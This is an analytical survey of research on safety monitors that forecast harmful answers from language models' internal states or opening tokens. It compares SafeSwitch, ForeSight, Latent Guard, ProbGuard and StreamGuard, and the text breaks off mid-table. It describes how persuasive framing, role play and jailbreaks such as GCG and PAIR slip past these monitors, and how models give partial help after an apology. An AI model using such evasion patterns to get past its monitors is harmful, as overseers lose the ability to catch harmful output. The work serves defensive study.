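Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its hidden state for each token at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the first answer token. Many probes use hidden states from the end of the prompt because the model has processed the whole request by then but has not written anything.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

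p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if the hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.2, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60.

To train the probe, a developer runs the target model on many prompts, records the hidden states, and has a safety judge label the model's finished answers. The developer then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels. In use, the probe needs only hidden states that the target already computes, but the operator must have access to them. This rules out models available only through a company's interface.

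To predict answers, a probe must be trained on labels for answers. If it is trained on labels for prompts, it is an input guard that reads hidden states. HERALD, which Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) describe in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, is such a guard. It tracks how far the hidden state points in a "harmful" direction from layer to layer and classifies the prompt by the shape of that curve. With one of its four target models, it recognised jailbreaks better than four separate guard models. But all its tests measured whether it could identify harmful prompts, so they don't show whether it can predict what the target would have answered.

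### Evidence that models prepare output in advance

Predicting an answer from a hidden state is possible only if the state holds information about more than the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an early open model. After the words "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into the model while it processed an unrelated text, and checked whether "York" and "City" still followed. When they optimised the text around the copied state for this purpose, they recovered later tokens with up to 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for a table of common word pairs.

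The test covered at most three tokens beyond the next one, and only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. For the token after next, accuracy ranged from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when its confidence was above 90%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare words further ahead. When the model wrote rhyming verse, internal features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before it wrote the line that would end in one of them. Suppressing those features and activating others changed the line's ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

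Other models may contain such information without using it. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information when it wrote the line. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. A plan must affect both the planned word and the words leading up to it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. By that standard, even large models seldom plan far ahead.

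A gate can work even if the model does not plan in this strict sense, because a reliable correlation between the hidden state and the answer is enough for a prediction. Dong and colleagues used probes to predict six properties of whole answers from the hidden state, including the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal a story would feature and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. In the two tasks where they followed the signal through the answer, it was strong at the start, weaker in the middle and strong again towards the end.

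Beating chance on such tasks doesn't show that the model has planned anything, because a classifier that read only the text could also learn that complicated problems need more steps than simple ones. Safety probes have the same problem, since a request for bomb instructions looks dangerous in the text as well as in the hidden state.

### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, split the prediction into two parts. One probe estimates whether the request is harmful, and another estimates whether the model will comply. The system multiplies the estimates:

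P(unsafe answer) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

The system multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. For a request that is 90% likely to be harmful, the result is 0.27 if the model is 30% likely to comply and 0.72 if it is 80% likely to comply. The model continues normally unless the result is above 0.5, in which case the system replaces the output layer, which converts the last hidden state into token probabilities, with a version trained on refusals that GPT-4o wrote. The rest of the model stays the same, so the system can reuse the computation it has already done on the prompt.

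Probes that read the last few layers at the end of the prompt predicted unsafe answers with an F1 score above 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that the probe flags). Splitting the task into separate estimates for the request and the model's compliance raised the score by at least four points over a single probe. Once the answer has begun, the request estimate gets worse but the compliance estimate improves, so the final system takes the compliance estimate after three answer tokens.

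To keep the probes from learning superficial features of harmful requests, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request as a harmless one with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party.

The results for four models show a large gain in safety and a smaller but clear loss on the borderline prompts in XSTest:

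| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Borderline prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5% → 61.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0% → 54.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0% → 55.5% |

The probe matters because Llama answered only 36.5% of the borderline prompts when it used the refusal layer for every request. SafeSwitch also addresses a weakness of gates that simply block, since Llama gave reasons or suggestions in 70% of its refusals with SafeSwitch and in 33% without it.

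The safety figures in the table are probably too good, because the harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied training data for the probes and the refusal layer. When Han and colleagues trained the refusal layer on a different benchmark, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%, even though the probes were still trained on SORRY-Bench.

The training labels also limit what SafeSwitch can predict. Han and colleagues labelled an answer unsafe only if the request was harmful and the model complied. A harmful answer to a harmless request, such as the thumbscrew answer in Hu and colleagues' study, therefore counts as safe, and the probes learn to classify it that way.

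### Gradient-controlled decoding

In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026), Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi of Amazon use a different internal signal, the gradient. Their method takes two possible openings for the answer, "Sure" and "Sorry", and calculates how strongly each of the model's parameters affects the probability of each opening. It uses these gradients only as a fingerprint of the prompt, without changing the parameters. The authors assume that harmful prompts have similar fingerprints.

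1. The developer calculates gradients for ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts, such as requests for bomb instructions and for a cake recipe. The method keeps the groups of parameters for which the harmful examples resemble each other much more than they resemble the harmless ones.
2. When a new prompt arrives, the system pairs it with "Sure" and then with "Sorry", and calculates both gradients.
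3. It compares each gradient with those of the harmful examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
4. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, the system starts the answer with words such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue from there.

An earlier method, GradSafe, used only "Sure". Requiring both signals should reduce false alarms, and Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer. That figure holds only for XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests as well as its 250 borderline prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, false alarms increased. The published rates, which are averages over three target models, correspond to roughly these counts:

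| Test set | False alarms: GradSafe → new method | Harmful prompts missed: GradSafe → new method |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (250 harmless, 200 harmful) | 32 → 15 | 10 → 18 |
| ToxicChat (4,717 harmless, 366 harmful) | 79 → 129 | 123 → 100 |

The new method is therefore stricter than GradSafe on one set and more lenient on the other, which looks more like a shift in the threshold than a general improvement. Its false positive rate of zero on a third set, AdvBench, is uninformative because that set contains no harmless prompts.

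Chiniya and colleagues present the forced opening as a guarantee that the first token is safe, however the system samples the rest. This doesn't cover the rest of the answer, since a model can apologise and then help. Their attack success rate for this method equals its miss rate, so it doesn't measure what the model wrote after the forced apology. The method uses imagined openings but never estimates which one the model would choose. It learns only from labels for example prompts, so it is an input guard built from the target model's internals.

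### ForeSight

ForeSight, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, comes closer to a real forecast because it learns from labels for finished answers. It lets the target model write one token and then reads the hidden states, which proved more accurate than reading them just before that token. The researchers assumed that the useful information makes up a small part of the hidden state, so ForeSight extracts it in three steps.

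1. **Select.** At each layer, a linear classifier learns to predict harmful answers while a penalty pushes its less useful weights towards zero. Each number in the hidden state gets a saliency, which is the difference between its weight for "harmful" and its weight for "harmless", ignoring the sign. ForeSight keeps the most salient numbers until they account for 35% of the total. If eight numbers had saliencies of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it would keep the first two, which make up 40%.
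2. **Group.** Many of the remaining numbers rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. ForeSight sorts them into at most 20 groups per layer and replaces each group with its average.
3. **Weight.** ForeSight multiplies each layer's averages by a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well that layer's classifier did on validation data. The worst layer gets 0 and drops out. A small neural network turns the combined list into a probability, and the system flags the answer at 0.5 or above.

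In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, these steps reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised the F1 score from 73.5 to 78.5. This amounted to four more correct verdicts on a test set of 86 answers.

Wang and colleagues tested ForeSight on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prompts from five safety benchmarks. They compared it with guard models that saw the first ten tokens of each answer. The table gives the F1 scores for ForeSight and two of the guards:

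| Benchmark | Llama: ForeSight | Llama: Llama Guard 3 | Llama: Qwen3Guard | Qwen: ForeSight | Qwen: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen: Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 54.4 | 65.4 | 83.1 | 56.6 | 45.5 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 74.5 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 44.8 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 57.9 | 69.1 |

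These scores and the accuracies in the paper are consistent with each score being the average of two F1 scores, one for harmful answers and one for safe answers. On that measure, a detector that never flags anything scores almost 50 when harmful answers are rare.

The underlying counts can be worked out for Llama's answers to HarmEval. The test set had 34 harmful answers and 52 safe ones. ForeSight caught 27 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught six and Qwen3Guard caught 11, and neither wrongly flagged a safe answer. Wang and colleagues instructed the guards to choose "safe" if the opening was too short or ambiguous, as ten tokens usually are, which helps explain why they flagged far fewer answers. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the guards saw the user's prompt. Its text says they did, but the instructions say they would see only the opening.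 ForeSight, meanwhile, had been trained on other answers to the same benchmark.

Some of the scores for Qwen are based on very few cases. Qwen gave only nine clearly harmful answers to the 550 prompts in HarmEval and nine to the 550 in CatQA, and most of those went into the training data. The HarmEval score of 83.1 depends on one or two harmful answers in the test set.

Three language models judged every answer, and Wang and colleagues removed the answers on which the judges disagreed. This took out 24% of Llama's answers and 13% of Qwen's, presumably including most of the hard cases, which a deployed gate can't leave out. On the removed answers, ForeSight's scores rose only weakly with the number of judges who voted "harmful" (average rank correlation 0.34).

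ForeSight also loses much of its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the other four:

| Training set | Average F1 elsewhere, Llama-3.1-8B | Average F1 elsewhere, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 58.6 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 52.7 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 41.9 | 59.6 |

When training and test prompts came from the same benchmark, the averages were 73.1 for Llama and 76.7 for Qwen. ForeSight still transferred better than the three other trained methods. But if these scores use the same measure, flipping a coin would score in the high 40s on Llama's answers, so training on CatQA or WildJailbreak barely helped predict answers on the other benchmarks.

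Wang and colleagues also changed the first-token hidden states directly to test whether the signal influences the answer. Pushing them away from the "harmful" direction reduced the share of harmful answers from 79% to 70%. Pushing them in a random direction reduced it to 74%, so about half of the effect did not depend on the direction ForeSight had found.

ForeSight makes the same kinds of mistakes as an input guard, which suggests that its predictions depend partly on the request, not only on the coming answer. It raised false alarms when a sensitive prompt got a safe or evasive answer, and it missed harmful answers when role play or a hypothetical scenario made the prompt look less dangerous.

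### Latent Guard and the two places to read

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model stores the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it in different places. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Harmfulness can be read from the hidden state at the last token of the user's text, and the decision to refuse from the hidden state at the last of the fixed tokens.

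Steering experiments, which add a vector to the model's hidden states, support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of the request. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact.

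A guard that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch jailbreaks that get past the model's own refusals. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard on this idea. At each layer, it separately averages the hidden states of about 100 harmful and 100 harmless example prompts. A new prompt's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the harmless average, averaged over all layers. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher. Zhao and colleagues found that it performed as well as Llama Guard 3 or better, and in their conference slides they describe it as especially good at detecting jailbreaks that use persuasion.

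Later work has been less favourable to Latent Guard. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions before the model starts its answer, which would weaken Latent Guard as well as the refusal. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Latent Guard often scores much lower than ForeSight, but the two sets of scores don't seem to use the same measure. For Qwen's answers to S-Eval, the reported scores are 33.3 for Latent Guard and 72.0 for ForeSight. Judging by the accompanying accuracy, 33.3 is the F1 score for harmful answers alone, and Latent Guard would get about 64 on ForeSight's measure. The same correction would remove Latent Guard's only win in F1, lowering its score for Llama's answers to CatQA from 70.5 to 42, against ForeSight's 63.7.

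### Separating judgment from plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined Latent Guard's premise in detail. (Theirs is a separate study from the comparison of seven models by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues.) They describe a probe's score for a prompt x as a mixture:

s(x) = a × J(x) + b × P(x) + noise

J, the judgment, measures how harmful the request is, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. P, the plan, rises with the probability that the model will refuse. The weights a and b determine which of the two dominates the score.

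Suppose that a harmful request has J = 0.8 and that a persuasive framing cuts P from 0.9 to 0.1 without affecting J. The score from a probe with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 drops only from 0.81 to 0.73. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the score drops from 0.89 to 0.17, and the probe lets the request through, as the model does.

On ordinary data the two probes would look alike, because models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar therefore used prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, they took all such prompts and calculated how often a randomly chosen prompt that A refused gets a higher score from A's probe than one that A answered. They did the same for B and combined the results:

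Π = (result for A) + (result for B) − 1

If the probes read only the request and give it the same score, Π is zero. Suppose A refuses prompts 1 and 2, B refuses prompts 3 and 4, and both probes score the four prompts 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. When each prompt A refuses is compared with each prompt it answers, the refused prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so A's result is 0.75. B refuses the prompts A answers, and vice versa, so its result is 0.25, and Π = 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. If each probe instead scored every prompt its own model refuses above every prompt that model answers, both results would be 1 and Π would be 1.

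In practice, even the probability that the model's first token opens a refusal scores only 0.45 to 0.49, partly because the refusal labels are imperfect. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the user's text and 0.23 just before the answer. The researchers thus confirmed across many models Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the judgment, which can be read at the end of the user's text, and the plan, which can be read just before the answer. Reading one layer at a time, they found that the plan appears about halfway through the network.

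The test would miss any part of a plan that all the models shared, because that part would cancel out and look like judgment. Every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans are far from identical, but some overlap is likely.

### How much the probes catch

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested detection on 2,248 requests with misleading wording. The 1,712 harmful ones contain slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The 536 harmless ones either use the same kind of jailbreak tactics or contain violent words, as in a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay.

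The researchers tested 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with 38 probes, each a different combination of probe type, training set and reading position. They compared the probes with each model's own refusals. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

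| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before the answer | 44% |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's text | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the user's text | 32% |
| Small neural network, end of the user's text | 36% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 35% |
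| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Latent Guard performed best at the position its design avoids. The gap between 44% and 32% overstates its advantage because the two medians come from different models. Within each model, the median gain over the refusal was 7.4 percentage points.

The word-count classifier uses no information about the target model. It counts words and pairs of words in the prompt and gives more weight to rare ones. For all 15 models, it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than Latent Guard did at the end of the user's text. A randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 75% of the time with the word-count classifier and 62% of the time with Latent Guard. The classifier had 2,000 training examples of each kind and Latent Guard had 100, but Latent Guard reached only 65% when given the same 2,000.

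The linear probe and the small network reached about 81%, better than the word counts. They had no general advantage over classifiers trained on the same examples with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small, separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. The hidden states of a model with billions of parameters added little here to what a much smaller model could extract from the text.

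On persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with a legitimising argument, the linear probe ranked prompts clearly better than the embedding classifier in every model, though it needed 2,000 examples of each kind. Latent Guard was weak on persuasion, and Llama Guard 3 beat it there too, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues' slides suggest.

Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones containing violent words much better than the model's refusals did. With a threshold set only on those harmless prompts, the linear probe at the end of the user's text caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusals did. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak text, such as a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, while the model refused 4% of them.

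### What the better probes read

Only probes that followed the model's plan clearly beat the model's own refusals. Every probe with Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain of 4 to 10 points, and none with Π of 0.18 or less gained more than 3. No probe had a Π between those values. Training on more examples of harmful and harmless requests made some probes worse. Just before the answer, the linear probe gained 8 points when trained on 100 examples of each kind and 3 points with 500, but lost 2.5 points with 2,000, while its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra examples trained it to classify requests rather than to detect the model's plan, which had given it its advantage.

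A probe that reads a model's decision can identify harmful prompts more accurately than the decision itself, partly because of how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each answer for stock phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as compliance. When someone asked Qwen3-8B for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, it answered that no credible scientific evidence supports the claim. The phrase search counted this as compliance, while the probe correctly flagged the prompt.

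Latent Guard, reading just before the answer, caught 94% of the harmful prompts that the median model refused and 18% of those counted as answered. Compared with the model's own refusals, the probe loses 0.32 × 0.06 = 2 points by missing 6% of the refused prompts and gains 0.68 × 0.18 = 12 points by catching 18% of the others. In a sample of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts, a language model classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the rest were partial answers, toned-down versions or refusals without a stock phrase. Much of the probe's gain therefore comes from the crude way refusals were counted. Some of it is real, because the probe also flagged a few prompts that the model fully answered, such as a misspelled request for a fake earthquake warning about Tokyo.

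The phrase search also counted some replies as refusals when they were not. Among replies to persuasive harmful prompts, 39 contained a stock refusal, but only 17 of those were refusals. Many of the others apologised and then gave partial help. Gradient-controlled decoding could fail in the same way, with the model giving partial help after the forced apology.

### Accuracy or independence

A probe that reads the model's plan predicts the model's behaviour well, but it shares the model's mistakes. For example, Gemma-3-12B explained how to create fake invoices when a request presented this as knowledge needed for fraud prevention, and Latent Guard passed the prompt at both positions. A probe that reads the request is more independent of the model, but it can do little more than an ordinary text classifier.

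The harmless request for synonyms for "murder" shows the same contrast. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the user's text, where the word "murder" triggered it. When Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused the request, the false alarm came only at the point just before the answer, where Latent Guard reproduced the model's mistake.

Latent Guard also uses internal signs that the model will refuse as evidence of harm, so it mostly flags requests the model is about to refuse. It therefore prevents few harmful answers, as does a gate that blocks whenever the model predicts that it will refuse.

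*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found the same pattern in separate guard models, which have no access to the target model's plan. Guards and internal monitors flagged refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to both the guard and the model reacting to how explicit a request's purpose is. Training on less explicit versions of harmful requests reduced the gap but somewhat worsened performance on harmless text.

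SafeSwitch's formula makes better use of the model's plan, because its risk estimate rises when the model is likely to comply. The estimate still depends on recognising the request as harmful. If a persuasive framing lowers the estimated probability of harm to 0.2, even a correct forecast of 95% compliance gives a risk of only 0.19 (0.2 × 0.95), and the system lets the answer through. Probes predict refusals well but have little advantage in judging whether requests are harmful, so a developer could take the compliance estimate from a probe and the harm estimate from a separate classifier. None of these studies tested that combination.

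ForeSight is meant to avoid the split by learning directly from harmful answers. But most of its prompts come from collections of harmful requests, for which a harmful answer and a failure to refuse are nearly the same thing, so it may have learned mainly to predict whether the model will comply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar did not test ForeSight or any other probe trained on judged answers, so their result doesn't rule out that such training helps. A test would need many harmless requests that lead to harmful answers, and harmful requests that lead to safe ones.

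An independent check can do much better than the probes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested Jev, a commercial model that compares a prompt with a written definition of harm and returns a probability, on the same reworded prompts. With its threshold set to match the target model's false alarm rate, Jev caught 67% of the harmful prompts, including about half of those the target had answered. At its normal threshold, though, persuasive framing changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had flagged in plain form.

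## Estimating risk from the first few tokens of an answer

The first words of an answer often indicate what the rest will say. A gate can let the target model start answering, withhold the text from the user, and predict from the opening whether the full answer would be harmful. ForeSight makes this prediction from the hidden states at the first token. Other gates use only the text or the token probabilities, so an operator can run them without access to the model's internals.

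### Forecasting harm and detecting it

Many services check answers while the model is writing them, but most of these checks look for harm that has already appeared. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such check, the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each new token and stops the answer once it has judged a set number of tokens harmful. After seeing only the first 18% of the tokens on average, it was about as accurate as classifiers that read whole answers. Harmful answers in FineHarm, the dataset built for this monitor, average 416 words, so a user could read about 75 words of one before the monitor stopped it.

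Newer gates are usually compared with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced. It labels the answer safe, controversial or unsafe at every token, and its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe. To find where harm begins in a training answer, its developers sampled continuations from each opening and took the earliest opening from which most continuations were unsafe. A language model then had to confirm that the text up to that point was already harmful. The guard therefore learns to detect the point where harm begins, although its developers used forecasts to find that point in the training answers.

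*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may label it safe because it contains no instructions yet, while a forecaster should rate it high-risk if the likely continuations are harmful. Other openings are ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Because such an opening could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure, the forecast has to be a probability.

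### The risk of an opening

The risk of an opening o is the expected harm of the answers that start with it:

R(x, o) = E[J(x, y)], with y drawn from the target model's answers to x that begin with o

Before the first token, R(x, o) equals the R(x) of earlier sections. R(x) is the average of R(x, o) over all openings of a given length, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model starts its answer to a jailbreak with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and that 1% of the "Sorry" answers and 80% of the "Sure" answers are harmful. Then R(x) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089.

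A gate that decides before the first token must treat all these answers alike. If it passes them, 8.9% of the requests end in harm. A gate that waits for one token can block every answer that starts with "Sure", which reduces that share to 0.9%. It also blocks the harmless answers that start with "Sure", but these make up only 2% of the total.

Nobody can calculate R(x, o) exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling. They give a model the prompt and the opening, let it complete the answer N times, and have a safety judge label each complete answer. The estimate is the share of harmful answers:

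R̂(x, o) = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

If the true risk is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and N = 16, it is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, so an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 would be unsurprising. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. When the risk is small, the estimate is often zero. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, all sixteen samples are safe 85% of the time.

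The developers sample answers only during training. They collect estimates for thousands of openings and train a guard model to predict them. The deployed guard makes one prediction for each opening it checks, which takes little compute. Sampling errors matter less than in a gate that samples answers for every request. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so if similar openings get estimates of 7/16, 8/16 and 9/16, the guard learns to predict about 0.5.

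The judge's errors do not average out in this way. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges on a set of answers, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. The paper's own judge, CalibEval, flagged 5.8% of the safe answers, while GPT-5 flagged 41%. Both caught nearly all the harmful ones. On this set, the estimated share of harmful answers would be 50% with CalibEval and 70% with GPT-5, and guards trained on the two judges' labels would differ in the same way.

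Another method uses less compute because it skips the sampling and gives every opening the label of the one finished answer it came from. According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained this way. This is equivalent to setting N = 1, so the standard error is 0.5 when the true risk is 0.5. Kavumba and colleagues object that the method labels words such as "I" and "The" unsafe whenever a harmful answer begins with them. With enough examples, the labels would average to the true risk if harmful answers were as common in the training data as in the model's real output. But safety datasets usually contain far more of them, because developers collect harmful answers on purpose.

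### ProbGuard

Huang and colleagues' gate, ProbGuard, reads the probabilities the target model gave to possible tokens instead of the tokens it picked. The reasoning is that a model that starts with "Sure" at a probability of 0.95 is in a different state from one that starts with "Sure" at 0.55 and nearly wrote "Sorry". At each step, ProbGuard does the following:

1. It takes the target model's 50 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
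2. It converts each token into an embedding from the guard's own model, so the method works for target models with different vocabularies.
3. It averages the embeddings, weighted by probability. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, the result is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second.

The guard, a version of Qwen3-8B, takes the prompt and the list of averages and returns a risk. As described, its input doesn't include the token the model picked. In the earlier example, the guard would get the same input after the first token whether the model picked "Sure" or "Sorry", although the risks are 0.8 and 0.01. The picked token affects the guard's input only through the next step's probabilities, so this design needs several tokens to work well.

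Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts, using openings of 5 to 15 tokens and 16 continuations of each. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, each applied to 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench. Every guard had to decide after ten tokens, and GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench |
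|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.83% | 0.67% |

The two percentages for the largest version correspond to nine successful attacks out of 1,200, compared with 29 for Llama Guard 3 and 550 without a defence. This is a strong result on attacks, but the main text reports no false positive rate on harmless prompts. The 5.8% is for the judge that labelled the training samples, not for the gate. All of ProbGuard's training prompts were harmful, and Huang and colleagues set each guard's threshold to give the best F1 score on held-out data from PKU, one of the datasets that supplied those prompts. It is therefore hard to guess how many ordinary requests ProbGuard would block.

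A more thorough test of the accuracy of ProbGuard's risk estimates used three target models and three datasets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the share of 16 sampled answers that were harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into ten groups, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean observed share in each group. Lower is better for both. For Qwen3-8B on PKU, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249, against 0.1151 and 0.0979 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The square root of 0.0141 is about 0.12, so a typical prediction was off by about 12 percentage points. ProbGuard's worst Brier score was 0.069, for Llama-3-8B on the S-Eval dataset, which corresponds to a typical error of about 26 points.

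Part of this error comes from the observed shares. When Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 samples with estimates from 128, the typical difference was 0.071, and 3.6% of the openings switched between safe and unsafe. The squared difference is about 0.005, roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score on the same data.

The task was harder for the other guards, because their developers had trained them to classify text, not to predict the share of harmful continuations. Some did worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which can never give a Brier score above 0.25. PolyGuard, for example, scored 0.59 for Qwen3-8B on PKU.

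Most of ProbGuard's advantage seems to come from its training target. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that took the chosen tokens as input, as an ordinary guard does, instead of token probabilities. Its Brier score for Qwen3-8B was 0.0159, so training on sampled risks accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 0.1151 to 0.0141. The probabilities helped more on a model that had supplied no training data. After training on Qwen3-8B alone, the scores for Llama-3-8B were 0.0286 with tokens and 0.0227 with probabilities. The token version would still be a large improvement for an operator whose provider does not reveal token probabilities.

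It is less clear how much the opening tokens contribute to ProbGuard's estimates. Its Brier score improved only from 0.0174 with 5 tokens to 0.0157 with 20. Five tokens may be enough to show whether a model is refusing, but ProbGuard also takes the prompt as input, and the main text includes no version trained on the same risks and given only the prompt. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from estimating R(x) well from the prompt, rather than from the opening.

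### StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues' StreamGuard reads ordinary text and updates its forecast at every token. It stops the answer when two forecasts in a row exceed 0.5. The training target for each opening was the average safety score of 16 continuations, four each from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

One test used 813 harmful answers in which annotators marked the sentence where the harm begins. An intervention counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. A second test used a version of the XSTest benchmark to measure false positives on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

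| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

At the largest size, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64, at the same false-alarm rate. But StreamGuard's lead in timely interventions shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.6 against the smaller Qwen guard, which did better than the larger one. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard also gained some of its advantage by raising more false alarms.

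A guard counts as "on time" even if it reacts at the last word of a harmful sentence, so the 92.6% figure doesn't show how often StreamGuard intervened before any harmful text appeared. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, because the two guards differ in their underlying models and training data. StreamGuard's training even relied on a Qwen3Guard model to score the sampled continuations.

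A comparison of training targets comes closer to isolating this effect, because everything else stayed the same:

| Training target | On time | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
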